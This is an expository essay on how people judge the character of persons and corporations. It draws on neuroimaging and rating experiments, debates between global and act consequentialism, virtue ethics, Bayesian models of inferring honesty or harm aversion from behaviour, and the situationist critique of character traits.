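Two teams have used brain scanners to look for the same resemblance between companies and persons. Plitt, Savjani and Eagleman (2015), in *Are corporations people too?*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Participants considered actions by people or corporations, some good (donating money), some neutral (buying a printer) and some bad (breaking the law). People and corporations activated similar brain networks, including regions active when someone thinks about other people's minds.

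Good deeds by people produced slightly stronger positive emotions than good deeds by corporations, and bad deeds by corporations produced slightly stronger negative emotions than bad deeds by people. Corporations' neutral acts produced brain activity that looked more like the response to bad acts than to good ones. According to Big Think's *Our Brain Treats Corporations Like Individual People*, 40 people watched short videos of these acts. Marginal Revolution's *The neuroscience of corporations* (2015) reproduces an account in which only some of the 40 saw the acts and the rest served as controls. If so, the comparison rests on fewer people.

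Jenkins and colleagues found a similar overlap in 19 people. They first located the regions of each participant's brain that responded more to stories about someone's beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Participants then read that George Hailwood was sure rutabaga production was falling, that a company called United Food Corp. was sure of it, or that statistics showed it. The regions responded more to the sentences about Hailwood and the company than to those about statistics, and the researchers detected no difference between Hailwood and the company. They also detected no difference between the two when participants predicted whether each would recall contaminated asparagus or cover the incident up.

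The two studies support each other, but neither repeats the other's design. Inferring a kind of reasoning from an active brain region is also risky, because other kinds of thinking may activate the region too. Suppose a region is active in 90% of tasks that involve thinking about minds and in 30% of other tasks, and that both kinds of task are equally common. When the region is active, the probability that someone is thinking about minds is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the region is active in 60% of other tasks, the probability falls to 60%.

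Jenkins and colleagues had some protection against this problem. Earlier research had found that one of their regions, the right temporo-parietal junction, responds to beliefs but much less to hunger or physical appearance, and that words such as "think" do not activate it on their own. Their participants were therefore probably thinking about beliefs of some kind. Whose beliefs is less clear, since Jenkins and colleagues grant that participants may have pictured individual members of the company. The study also had only 19 participants, so its failure to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The scanner recorded the brain in blocks of about 36 cubic millimetres, each large enough to contain many neurons doing different things.

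Even if people use the same process to work out what persons and companies think, that leaves much of their moral judgment unexplained. A detective and a friend might work out what a suspect wanted in the same way, yet feel differently about him. Rai and Diermeier's participants attributed intentions to both companies and people but reserved their sympathy for people. The Wall Street Journal's *Our Brains Say That Corporations Are People, Too* reports that the researchers did not take their findings to support or weaken the legal idea of corporate personhood. That seems right, because a court has to decide what rights a company should have, and similar brain activity is no reason to grant any particular one.

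### The same deed by a company and by a person

Studies disagree about whether people judge a company more harshly than an individual for doing the same thing. Haran (2013) found that people see a contract as more like a promise when an individual signs it than when an organisation does. They therefore see an individual who breaks a contract as acting immorally, while an organisation that breaks one may seem to be making a legitimate business decision. In an experiment by Tyler and Mentovich (2010), participants read that either a company or a single supervisor had systematically discriminated against women in hiring, and they judged the supervisor more harshly.

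Other comparisons had the opposite result. In one, 735 adults in six countries used a five-point scale to rate ten misdeeds, including avoiding taxes, lying about a rival online and negligently polluting a stream. The average rating was 3.92 among those who read that businesses had committed the misdeeds and 3.72 among those who read that individuals had. The gap was larger among 129 students at an American university, whose average ratings were 3.80 for businesses and 3.45 for individuals.

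At least part of this gap comes from what people assume about the facts. Even when a description fixed the size of the misdeed, such as ten gallons of insecticide dumped in a lake, participants tended to think a business had harmed more people than an individual had. Another 301 adults read about a pesticide that had affected people living near a field. Some read that the culprit was a man called Steve, and others that it was an organisation called Stuza. Some also learned a further fact about what had happened. The table gives their average ratings of how unethical the act was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

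| Further fact | Stuza | Steve | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.30 | 3.66 | 1.64 |
| The pesticide affected only two people | 4.36 | 3.86 | 0.50 |
| The supplier had sent the wrong pesticide | 2.32 | 1.85 | 0.47 |

When people were given either further fact, the difference between Steve's and Stuza's ratings was much smaller and no longer statistically significant, although Stuza's was still higher. People seem to have judged Stuza partly by guessing how much harm it had done and how far it was to blame.

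Judgments also depend on the kind of organisation. When 506 adults judged several misdeeds, for-profit organisations scored 5.27 on the same scale. Family businesses scored 4.54 and government agencies 4.60, close to the 4.51 for an individual. Nonprofit organisations scored 4.88, which was not reliably different from the for-profit score. Readers might therefore judge the bakery less harshly if a newspaper called it a family business rather than a food company, even though the loaf and the votes were the same.

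The findings may conflict less than they appear to, because the misdeeds were so different. Companies often break contracts and pay compensation, so people may think different norms apply to them. Discrimination suggests prejudice, which people treat as strong evidence of bad character and may find easier to imagine in a supervisor than in a company. When a company pollutes, people assume the worst about how many people it harmed. This explanation fits the results but was proposed after they were known. A proper test would include all these misdeeds in one experiment and vary the wrongdoer, the harm and the motive separately.

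The judge's politics also matter. *Anti-Egalitarians Are Lenient Toward Corporate Misconduct* (2025) reports that people who favour inequality between groups tend to be more lenient towards corporate wrongdoing. According to PsyPost, the research began from an apparent paradox. Supporters of corporate personhood tend to be less egalitarian, yet one might expect people who see a company as a person to blame it more. The evidence was mixed on whether perceptions of a company's mind explain the leniency. An average rating of a company can therefore hide a disagreement between groups of judges as well as a difference between companies and people.

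### From how people judge to how they should

Uhlmann and colleagues state that moral psychology aims to explain how people make moral judgments, not how they ought to make them. But they also defend several kinds of judgment that other psychologists have called biases. People are more likely to say that a driver caused an accident if he was speeding home to hide cocaine than to hide a present. People also blame a tennis player more for ordering a rival a meal that contains an allergen than for failing to warn him about one. Uhlmann and colleagues think such judgments can be reasonable for someone trying to find out who is good and who is bad.

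This defence is plausible for the tennis player. It may take a worse person to cause harm actively than to let it happen, so anyone deciding whom to trust has reason to care about the difference. The defence is less plausible for the driver, because the cocaine is evidence about his character but has no bearing on whether his speeding caused the crash. In another experiment, participants read about a customer who left a restaurant without paying, and they remembered the bill as larger if he had done it on purpose than if he had forgotten. His dishonesty may justify a low opinion of him, but it had no effect on the price of the meal.

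Uhlmann and colleagues also suggest that participants may have been right about the man who beat the cat, because cruelty to animals strongly predicts a lack of empathy and later antisocial behaviour. That would justify a low opinion of him, but not a lower one than of the man who beat his girlfriend, since violence against a partner presumably predicts bad behaviour too. A fair test would compare the later behaviour of men who beat animals with that of men who beat their partners.

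The fact that people judge companies this way shows that companies deserve it only if people judge such cases well. Investigators can partly check whether they do. For example, if a company's pesticide affected only two people, a harsh verdict has less support if the people who gave it assumed there were more victims. But more ratings can't settle the moral question of whether a powerful company should meet a higher standard than Steve even when the harm is equal.

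The same applies to sympathy. People may be right that a bankrupt company feels nothing, but its employees and owners do, and someone who withholds sympathy from the company may forget about them. A model trained to predict people's ratings would copy these habits along with the sound judgments. It would rate Stuza more harshly than Steve without evidence that Stuza did more harm, and a test that compared its answers with people's ratings would score that as correct.

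## Whether a theory of right action can also judge character

People judge character partly apart from acts, but they may be mistaken to do so. A moral theory could settle whether they are if it applied one standard to both. Consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their outcomes, have made the most ambitious attempt at such a standard. If it works, a model that already evaluates acts by their outcomes only needs a longer list of things to evaluate. Jeremy, the program that adds up pleasures, could add up those that result from Ruth's being honest as well as those that result from her handing in the money.

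### One standard for everything

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no other available act has a better outcome. It does not cover rules, motives or character. Some consequentialists do cover them, by judging one kind of thing directly by its outcomes and everything else by its relation to that thing. Rule consequentialists, for example, look for the set of rules whose general acceptance would do the most good, and call an act right if it complies with those rules. Someone could also start with acts, and call a motive right if it leads to right acts.

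Global consequentialism is the view that acts, motives, rules, institutions and other objects are each assessed directly by their consequences. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who coined the term, hold that the right thing of any kind is the best thing of that kind, the one that maximises value. So the right set of motives for Ruth is the one that would do more good than any other set she might have had. Shelly Kagan extends the test to atoms, the weather and sewer systems, and Derek Parfit to climates and the colour of people's eyes. Ord (2008), in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, traces the idea back to Jeremy Bentham, who thought that motives were good or bad only because of their effects.

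Pettit and Smith's main argument is that a motive can have effects that don't come from any act. If two people know that they wish each other well, each feels reassured before either has done anything. A club's members may worry less because their treasurer is honest, even in a year when she handles no money. Judging motives only by the acts they produce would leave out these benefits.

Global consequentialists disagree about whether "right" applies to things other than acts. Pettit and Smith think it does, while Parfit says only which motives or climates would be best, and keeps "ought" for what people do. Ord shows that the wider use needs care. If killing Helen would do less harm than killing anyone else, Pettit and Smith's formula makes her the right person for Maxwell to kill, although he ought not to kill anyone. Ord would call someone the right person to kill only if killing them were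 also no worse than killing nobody. He also points out that the best motives for a person to have may differ from the best motives for her to aspire to, or for someone else to instil in her. A global consequentialist who evaluates Ruth's honesty must therefore say whether she is evaluating Ruth's having it, aspiring to it or being taught it.

According to *Ord on Global Consequentialism* (2009), the narrower use, which keeps "right" for acts, is just act consequentialism under another name, since act consequentialists already rank outcomes and can say which motives would lead to the best ones. *Reasons Deflate Global Consequentialism* (2009) makes a similar case against the wider use, assuming that any substantive claim about what is right must concern reasons. Greaves (2020) defends the view in *Global consequentialism* but thinks it unclear whether it is better than simply stressing that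 everything can be ranked by value.

### Jack at the cathedral

The best-known objection is older than the name "global consequentialism". Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, defined motives as wants and desires that tend to give rise to acts, and argued that the best motive can lead to the wrong act. His example is Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. Jack is so eager to see everything that he stays all day, even studying some carvings he doesn't much enjoy, so he misses dinner, drives for hours in the dark and has trouble finding a bed. He knows he would have been happier on balance if he had left earlier. But if he had cared more about maximising happiness, he would have enjoyed the whole visit less.

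Some invented numbers show how the conflict arises:

| Jack's main motive | Enjoyment of the visit | Effect of when he leaves | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To see everything | 12 | −3 (stays late) | 9 |
| To maximise happiness | 5 | 0 (leaves early) | 5 |

Staying late leaves Jack worse off by 3, so an act consequentialist calls it wrong. But the motive that made him stay, his eagerness to see everything, is better by 4 than the alternative. His extra enjoyment can't justify staying late, because it came from that eagerness and not from staying late.

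It isn't contradictory for a right motive to lead to a wrong act. To get a contradiction, critics add two general principles about what people ought to do. McDougal (2022), in *When a Free Act Costs a Motive*, sets out the argument, which runs as follows in Jack's case:

1. Jack ought to have the motive with the best outcome, which is wanting only to see everything.
2. Jack ought to perform the act with the best outcome, which is leaving early.
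3. If a person ought to do one thing and ought to do another, he ought to do both.
4. So Jack ought to leave early while wanting only to see everything.
5. If a person ought to do something, he can do it.
6. So Jack can leave early while wanting only to see everything.
7. But he can't, because anyone with that motive would stay.

Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other. Philosophers had questioned steps 3 and 5 before Adams wrote. A global consequentialist could reject either step, but would then have to admit that nobody can fully live up to the theory.

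Feldman (2012), in *On the consistency of act- and motive-utilitarianism*, defends combining act and motive utilitarianism against Adams. As McDougal explains it, Feldman rejects step 2. Feldman considers all the ways Jack's day could still go at a given time. In the best of them, Jack wants only to see everything, and whenever he has that motive he stays late. By two in the afternoon, leaving early is no longer open to him, so it can't be what he ought to do. McDougal counts Greaves among the others who deny that the apparently right act is right.

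According to *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Might’?*, Feldman's defence relies on far too restrictive a view of a person's alternatives. In McDougal's example, Cruella finds a lost puppy, and her cruel motives lead her to torture it. If her motives leave her no alternative, then on Feldman's account the torture isn't wrong. A theory that excuses cruel acts because the person is cruel is unlikely to give sensible verdicts on character.

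McDougal offers a different defence, which depends on whether motives determine acts. If they don't, step 7 is false. Jack could leave early while wanting only to see everything, and if he stays, that is his own failing. If motives do determine acts, Jack may still be able to leave, in the ordinary sense that nothing is stopping him. But he would leave only if he had a different motive, and what he would lose by having that motive counts against leaving. The right comparison is then between the totals of 9 and 5, so he ought to stay. Similarly, a mother carrying her daughter can pick up her fussing son, but she ought not to if she would have to put the girl down and cause a much worse tantrum.

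This works only if an act's outcome includes the conditions the act requires as well as the effects it causes. McDougal accepts that some consequentialists will resist this. It would also make action-based models harder to build, because predicting what would happen after Jack left would no longer be enough to determine whether he should leave. A model would also need information about what he wants and what would be lost if he wanted something else.

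Adams objected that anyone who accepts both views must conclude that it is often morally better not even to try to do what one ought. He argued that obligations people may take so lightly hardly seem to be obligations. His objection doesn't depend on the two views contradicting each other. McDougal replies that if motives don't determine acts, Jack could still leave early for a moral reason, just as a visitor who longs to take photographs can respect a ban on cameras. Adams's objection seems to count mainly against calling every small loss of happiness wrong. He accepted that acts and motives could conflict without making morality trivial, as when the love that makes someone a good friend prevents him from doing an important duty.

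### Sarah and the five patients

Even if global consequentialism is consistent, it may be unnecessary. Thornley argues in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?* that act consequentialists can say just as much about character while judging only acts. In the main example, a doctor called Sarah kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. Nobody will find out, and the victim has no family or friends.

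Act consequentialists must call the killing right, yet most people feel that something is badly wrong with Sarah. Global consequentialists can explain this feeling by saying that her act is right but her ruthless motives are wrong, since ruthlessness does harm in most situations. They can also answer the question "What kind of person ought I to be?", while act consequentialists seem unable to explain the feeling or answer the question.

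Act consequentialists could say that Sarah's motives are bad, meaning that better ones would have better results. Thornley thinks this may satisfy some people, but the question was what she ought to be like. They could also turn every claim about what Sarah ought to be into a claim about what she ought to do, for example by saying that she ought to develop compassionate motives instead of saying that she ought to have them.

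Thornley takes up a problem that Ord found with this translation. Motives take time to change. If Sarah began to develop compassion just before the operation, she would have to start by acting compassionately, which means sparing the donor and letting five patients die. She would also stay fairly ruthless for a while and keep treating later patients badly. Starting then would be wrong, so she does nothing wrong by not starting. Yet a global consequentialist can still say that she ought to have compassionate motives at that moment.

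Thornley's solution is to look at the rest of Sarah's life, using three hypotheses about how motives and acts are connected:

- People become compassionate or ruthless by acting that way in ordinary situations.
- The more compassionate or ruthless people's motives are, the more likely they are to act that way.
- A person will kill the donor if and only if he or she has extraordinarily ruthless motives.

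Thornley also assumes that most situations are ordinary, and that the right act in an ordinary situation is the compassionate one. The killing then shows that Sarah is extraordinarily ruthless. She must have become so by acting ruthlessly in ordinary situations, which was wrong, and she will probably do so again. On this account, people are uneasy about her right act because it is evidence of wrong ones. Act consequentialists can also advise people to develop compassion when there is time, because acting rightly in ordinary situations makes people compassionate, and compassionate people are more likely to act rightly.

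The first and third hypotheses are too strong as stated, so Thornley weakens them to claims about probability. Let *K* mean that Sarah killed the donor, and *R* that she has extraordinarily ruthless motives. The third hypothesis now holds only that ruthless people are more likely to kill the donor, or P(*K* | *R*) > P(*K*). By Bayes' theorem,

P(*R* | *K*) = P(*R*) × P(*K* | *R*) / P(*K*).

The fraction P(*K* | *R*) / P(*K*) is greater than 1, so P(*R* | *K*) is greater than P(*R*). Learning that Sarah killed the donor should therefore make people more confident that she is ruthless. The theorem alone doesn't determine how much more confident they should be. If ruthless doctors were five times as likely as the average doctor to kill the donor, confidence of 1% would rise only to 5%, which seems too little to justify strong unease.

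Thornley then reasons that since the killing is evidence of ruthlessness, and ruthlessness is evidence of other wrong acts, the killing is evidence of other wrong acts. This requires a further assumption, because one thing can be evidence of a second, and the second of a third, without the first being evidence of the third. Some doctors might kill the donor out of devotion to saving lives, and treat their ordinary patients with great care. If enough of the doctors who would kill were like that, the killing would be evidence of right acts elsewhere. Thornley's inference holds if the killing is evidence about Sarah's other acts only because it is evidence about her ruthlessness.

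The hypotheses might also be false. If Sarah's motives neither affect her ordinary acts nor result from them, the killing is no evidence about the rest of her conduct, and the act consequentialist can't explain people's unease. But then the global consequentialist can't explain it by saying that ruthlessness makes her behave worse. Compassion might still make Sarah enjoy life more, however she acted. In that case, Thornley argues, her ruthlessness is evidence that she acted wrongly earlier by failing to develop compassion.

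In the last case, Sarah exists for only a moment and performs a single act, which is right. Her motives are ruthless and give her less joy than compassionate ones would. A global consequentialist must say her motives are wrong. Thornley thinks they are merely unfortunate, because she didn't choose them and has no time to change them.

Adams had described a harder case for Thornley, which involves judging people's whole lives. Martha thinks only of maximising happiness. She knows that everyone would be happier if she had other interests, but she has repeatedly tried and failed to develop any. Mary has always had such interests without trying, and her motives have done more good. Martha has acted as well as she could, so act consequentialists can't fault her. Adams thought a motive utilitarian would still have a reason to say that Mary had lived better. "Have I lived well?" is also a basic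 moral question, and a man who did his duty mainly from fear of hell lived less well than he would have with a better motive.

Here the global consequentialist can reach a verdict that the act consequentialist cannot. That verdict may not be correct, since many people would admire Martha more. Adams remarked that anyone who prefers Martha's conscientiousness is reluctant to judge motives by their usefulness at all.

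### What it is fitting to feel

That reluctance may be justified. McElwee argues in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* that judgments of character depend on fittingness, which is whether the object of an attitude merits it. Blame fits a culprit, for example, whatever good or harm the blame does. The distinction is easiest to see with beliefs. Suppose a detective would sleep better if he believed that the murderer was Jones, who is already in a cell. That might be a reason for him to try to acquire the belief, but it isn't a reason to think Jones did it.

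McElwee thinks feelings work in the same way. If someone does you a favor, you have reason to feel grateful, even if your gratitude will do no good. If a tyrant's henchmen will kill you unless you admire him, you have reason to try to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him admirable. McElwee thinks that calling a trait a virtue is partly saying that there is reason to admire people who have it.

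If a demon made malice regularly produce good consequences, people would have a strong reason to cultivate it, and a global consequentialist would have to call it the right character to have. McElwee thinks malice would still be a vice, because there is nothing admirable about wanting others to suffer.

In McElwee's second example, which involves no demon, Bob ought to help Andrea. He could do so from compassion or from a desire to humiliate her lover. If the malicious motive makes him more likely to succeed and in this case does no further harm, a global consequentialist must call it the right motive. McElwee thinks it is more natural to call compassion the right motive, even though it would have worse consequences. A compassionate Bob is pained by Andrea's suffering and wants it to end, whereas a malicious Bob takes pleasure in someone's humiliation.

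The same idea offers another explanation of people's mixed feelings about an act and the person who does it. Julia Driver, who defends global consequentialism, describes a compassionate woman who misses the chance to kill an evil dictator because she can't bring herself to strangle him with a shoelace. McElwee agrees that people should judge her act and her character separately. But hating to inflict pain is a fitting response to something bad, as well as useful. People can therefore use different tests to criticise her failure to kill him and to admire her character.

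Global consequentialists can reply that compassion generally does more good than malice. McElwee accepts this, but thinks it leaves out part of what is wrong with malice. They can also limit the options to fitting attitudes. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, notes that the best belief must first meet the standards for beliefs, such as responding to evidence. By the same reasoning, the best admiration would have to be merited by its object. But then consequences would only be used to choose among attitudes that already qualify as fitting.

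Pettit's main proposal is to count the attitude behind an act among the act's consequences. When a friend helps you move house, you benefit both from the help and from being able to rely on it, because the friend would have helped even if it had been less convenient. An opportunist gives you only the help. On this view, an honest Ruth and a frightened Ruth do different things for the club even if they hand in the same amount, because the honest one would have handed it in without an audit. Pettit's theory can therefore rank two outwardly identical acts, which is an improvement on Jeremy.

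It still seems to give too much weight to reliability. McElwee points out that fear of punishment might make people obey good laws more reliably than nobler motives do. There would then be good reason to encourage that fear, but it would be odd to call it a virtue.

A consequentialist could say that people condemn malice in the demon's world only because they have learned to fear it in the actual world, and intuitions about such strange cases can't rule that out. The comparison with belief is harder to dismiss, since few people think a comforting belief is justified because it is comforting.

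McElwee also thinks that some judgments of acts depend on which feelings are fitting. Suppose a man gives a third of his spare income and three evenings a week to helping the poor. He could do more good, but it seems absurd to say that he acts wrongly, because he doesn't deserve blame. The connection between wrongness and blame isn't exact, since an insult may be wrong even if the speaker isn't to blame because he has just had terrible news. But if McElwee is broadly right, an action-based model that classifies acts as wrong needs some account of when people deserve blame.

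### Whether Thornley's argument survives

Thornley's comparison between the two kinds of consequentialism largely holds, though there is some doubt about cases like Martha's. Thornley means it to show only that questions of character give no reason to prefer the global kind. McElwee also rejects global consequentialism, and Thornley acknowledges in a footnote that someone can judge acts by their consequences and motives by whether they are fitting.

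Thornley's argument does not show that verdicts on acts settle every question about character. In the demon's world, acting rightly might make people malicious, malicious people might be more likely to act rightly, and people might have good reason to develop malice. Thornley's account would then imply that people should develop malice, just as it implies that they should develop compassion in ordinary life. Even if that advice were sound, malicious people would still not be admirable.

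The same gap appears in Ruth's case, because fear of an audit could keep her record as clean as an honest treasurer's. A defender of the act-based approach could also consider hypothetical acts, such as what she would do if the audits stopped. Those would show whether she is honest or only afraid of an audit, and a model that evaluates acts can evaluate hypothetical ones.

Even a complete list of a person's real and hypothetical acts might leave out part of her character. A treasurer might despise the members and secretly hope the club will fail, but never be willing to take its money or treat anyone rudely, because she is proud of her own good conduct. If the members are decent people, her contempt is unfitting and seems to be a fault of character in itself, even if it never leads to a wrong act. Acts are still the main evidence of character, because contempt usually shows in what people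 do.

### Starting from the virtuous person

If we can't derive all judgments of character from judgments of acts, perhaps we can do the reverse. Adams took a step in this direction with what he called conscience utilitarianism, which says that a person has a duty to do something if and only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. Such a conscience wouldn't object to Jack's extra hour in the cathedral, but it would object to shoplifting even when the loss was tiny. A judgment about character settles which acts are duties, although usefulness still determines which conscience is best.

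Virtue ethicists go further and give up usefulness as the basic test. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse proposed that an act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. An honest treasurer would hand in the money, so a treasurer who hands it in out of fear also does the right thing, but without showing honesty. A model based on this definition would need an account of good character before it could judge any act.

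The main difficulty is that people who aren't virtuous get into situations that a virtuous person never would. Suppose Ruth took the club's money last spring. She ought to confess and pay it back. A virtuous treasurer would never have stolen it, so it makes no sense to ask what one would characteristically do in Ruth's position. Or suppose Ruth hasn't stolen anything but knows she is easily tempted. She ought to ask another member to countersign the cheques, although a perfectly honest treasurer might see no need for it.

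A virtue ethicist could instead define the right act as the one a virtuous person would advise. A virtuous person would probably advise Ruth to confess, for reasons such as that the money belongs to the club and the members are entitled to know what happened to it. But those facts seem to make confessing right whether or not anyone virtuous advises it. If so, virtuous people are good at recognising right acts, but their advice does not make those acts right.

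A virtue ethicist might answer that only people with good character reliably notice which facts matter and how much. That is plausible, especially in hard cases, and it would be a good reason to consult such people when building a model, as the builders of MedEthEx relied on an ethicist. But the model would not have to define a right act as whatever those people would do.

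## Inferring a person's character from what they do

The members of Ruth's club can't observe her honesty directly. They know that she handed in the money, and they have some idea of how honest and dishonest treasurers tend to behave. Bayes' rule, which Thornley used to connect a doctor's killing with her ruthlessness, turns this knowledge into a probability that Ruth is honest. To apply the rule, a model needs three things that an action-based model doesn't need: a list of the characters Ruth might have, a probability for each before she acts, and the probability that a person of each character would do what she did in her situation.

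### Ruth with and without an audit

Suppose every treasurer is either honest or an opportunist, and the members at first think Ruth is equally likely to be either. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Honest treasurer hands it in | Opportunist hands it in | Probability that Ruth is honest if she hands it in | Probability that she is honest if she keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
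| No audit | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Audit | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

If there is no audit and Ruth hands the money in, the calculation is

P(honest | hands it in) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.475 / 0.625 = 0.76.

An action-based model classifies handing in the money as right, whether or not there is an audit. The act raises the probability that Ruth is honest from 0.5 to 0.76 if there is no audit, but barely changes it if there is one. This is because opportunists facing an audit hand in the money almost as often as honest treasurers do. A program that received only the verdict "right" could not distinguish the two cases.

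The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely an honest treasurer is than an opportunist to hand the money in. Without an audit, the honest treasurer is about 3.2 times as likely to do so, and with an audit only 1.03 times. If Ruth's conduct on each occasion depends only on her character and the situation, these ratios multiply from one occasion to the next. She would have to hand in money about 37 times under audit to give the members as much evidence as she gives by doing it once without. After she had handed in the money three times without an audit, the probability that she is honest would be 0.97. If she then kept the money on a fourth such occasion, it would fall to 0.69, lower than it was after the first. One theft outweighs two honest acts because, on these numbers, honest people rarely steal but opportunists quite often behave well.

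The members also need to know what Ruth believed about the audit. If the auditor came in secret, the figures for no audit apply. If honest treasurers and opportunists each had an even chance of knowing about the audit, the members should average the two rows. An honest treasurer would then hand the money in with probability 0.965 and an opportunist with probability 0.625, so if Ruth hands it in, the probability that she is honest is 0.61.

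### How much someone minds hurting others

Real people's traits vary by degree, and those who judge them aren't given a table of probabilities. *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018) studied how people learn about a trait that comes in degrees. Participants predicted the choices of two agents who repeatedly decided whether to give another person painful electric shocks in return for money. The researchers had generated the choices with a formula. Participants predicted 50 choices by each agent and found out after each one whether they had been right. After every third choice, they rated the agent on a scale from nasty to nice and said how uncertain they were.

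The formula gives each agent a level of harm aversion, κ, between 0 and 1. If the more harmful option brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks, its value to the agent is

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs.

The agent chooses the more harmful option if V is positive. Suppose ten extra shocks pay an extra £10. For the bad agent (κ = 0.3), V is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so he accepts. For the good agent (κ = 0.7), V is −4, so he refuses. The bad agent would deliver a shock for about £0.43, and the good agent for about £2.40.

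Siegel and colleagues assumed that participants estimate κ, feel more or less sure of the estimate, and put it into the same formula to predict the next choice. When a choice surprises them, they revise the estimate roughly as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + uncertainty × prediction error.

A surprise of the same size therefore changes an unsure judge's opinion more than a confident judge's. This model did better than simpler ones that ignore uncertainty, and in the first study, which had 38 participants, it matched their predictions with 87% accuracy on average.

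| First study | Bad agent | Good agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual κ | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Participants' final estimate of κ, according to the model | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Final rating (0 = nasty, 100 = nice) | 43 | 79 |
| Average uncertainty (0 to 100) | 29 | 21 |
| Volatility of beliefs | −3.78 | −4.21 |

Participants judged both agents fairly accurately but felt less sure about the bad one. They also changed their minds about him more readily, as the last row shows. Volatility is on a logarithmic scale, where a less negative number means that beliefs shift more easily. The evidence itself doesn't explain the difference. The researchers had matched the information about the two agents, and an ideal Bayesian learner who saw the same choices would have had a volatility gap of only about 0.02, compared with the participants' 0.43.

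Participants in the experiment held their beliefs about the bad agent less firmly than their beliefs about the good agent, even though the two agents' choices were equally informative. This finding is different from the idea that bad acts reveal more than good ones, which applies in Ruth's case, where a theft is stronger evidence than an honest act.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that a threatening person makes people more alert and less certain. Two further experiments give this some support. When 111 people predicted the scores of a strong and a weak basketball player, their beliefs about the two were about equally volatile. But when 189 people learned about both the morals and the basketball skill of two equally skilled agents, their beliefs about the bad agent's skill were more volatile too. A separate group of 30 people expected an average κ of 0.45, which is slightly closer to the bad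 agent's than to the good one's. This small sample therefore doesn't support the alternative explanation that people expect others to behave well and so are surprised by bad behaviour.

In the last experiment, 364 people learned about an agent whose behaviour then became better or worse. They revised their ratings by 19 points on average if the agent had started out bad and by 15 if he had started out good. The difference was clearest when behaviour improved, and Siegel and colleagues think it may help people forgive. In the earlier studies, however, participants rated the good agent at about 80 out of 100, and the limited room for improvement may explain part of the difference. The researchers also excluded many online participants whose predictions were worse than chance, including 87 of 253 in the second study, so the results come from people who managed to learn the task. They acknowledge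 that taking money for painful but harmless shocks is a mild wrong, and that people may learn differently about a murderer.

Beliefs about a person's character can also affect judgments of that person's next act. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers gave one agent a better character than the other, then had participants rate how much blame or praise each choice deserved. Choices that caused more pain drew more blame and choices that brought more profit drew less, and both effects were stronger for the worse agent. Participants paid closer attention to the consequences of the worse agent's choices, rather than simply adding a fixed penalty for bad character.

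Harm aversion is a single number, so it can't represent a person who cares a great deal about some people and hardly at all about others. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) proposes a model in which people learn how much weight someone gives to other people's interests, along with the more general principles behind those weights. Such a model could in principle describe a treasurer who would never cheat her friends but would happily cheat a stranger.

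### Whether traits predict what people do

All these calculations assume that people have lasting traits that affect their conduct. Some philosophers, known as situationists, think people greatly exaggerate how far this is true. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Gilbert Harman's 1999 paper *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* argues that ordinary moral thought often commits the "fundamental attribution error" of overlooking the situation and too confidently explaining conduct by character. Harman found no evidence for character traits in the sense that matters to ethics, and wanted people to stop ascribing them.

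*Indispensability of Character* (2001), a reply to Harman, quotes a blunt version of the claim: apart from random variation, people act in much the same way in a given situation. The quoted source goes on to qualify this. If the blunt version were true, honest treasurers and opportunists would hand the money in equally often in each row of Ruth's table, and nothing Ruth did would be evidence about her character.

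Situationists rely on experiments in which a trivial difference in the situation has a large effect. Doris and Stich (2012), in *As a Matter of Fact*, list several:

| Who needed help | Situation and share who helped | Situation and share who helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who seemed to be in distress | Not in a hurry, 63% | In a hurry, 10% |
| An apparently injured man who had dropped some books | Normal noise, 80% | Lawnmower running nearby, 15% |
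| A woman who had dropped some papers | Had just found a dime, 88% | Had found nothing, 4% |

In Stanley Milgram's experiments, participants kept giving a screaming victim what they thought were electric shocks because an experimenter politely asked them to.

Doris and Stich argue that the evidence is very weak for robust traits, which would lead a person to behave compassionately or honestly in a wide variety of situations, including unfavourable ones. They don't deny that people differ in lasting ways. Upton describes situationism as the claim that a person's situation predicts and explains her behaviour better than her traits do. Even if that is true, a model can use both the situation and her traits, as the model of Ruth did with the audit.

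The first row of the table shows how ignoring the situation can mislead someone judging character. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone who would help in a hurry would also help with time to spare. Then out of 100 people, 10 would help either way, 53 would help only if they had time, and 37 would not help in either case. If someone with time to spare stops, there is only a 16% chance (10 out of 63) that she would also have stopped in a hurry. If someone in a hurry walks past, there is a 59% chance (53 out of 90) that he would have stopped if he'd had time. A judge who ignored the hurry would probably think too well of her and too badly of him.

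Defenders of character reply that one act is a poor measure of anybody, and that researchers should average over many. The dispute is an old one. Croom (2014) goes back to Hartshorne and May's 1928 research on honesty in schoolchildren, setting out how situationists use it and then reconsidering it. To see the force of the reply, suppose that the correlation between people's honesty on one occasion and their honesty on another is only 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If *r* is this correlation and *n* is the number of occasions, the correlation between one average over *n* occasions and another is

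*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Occasions observed | Correlation with the average of as many new occasions | Correlation with a single new occasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

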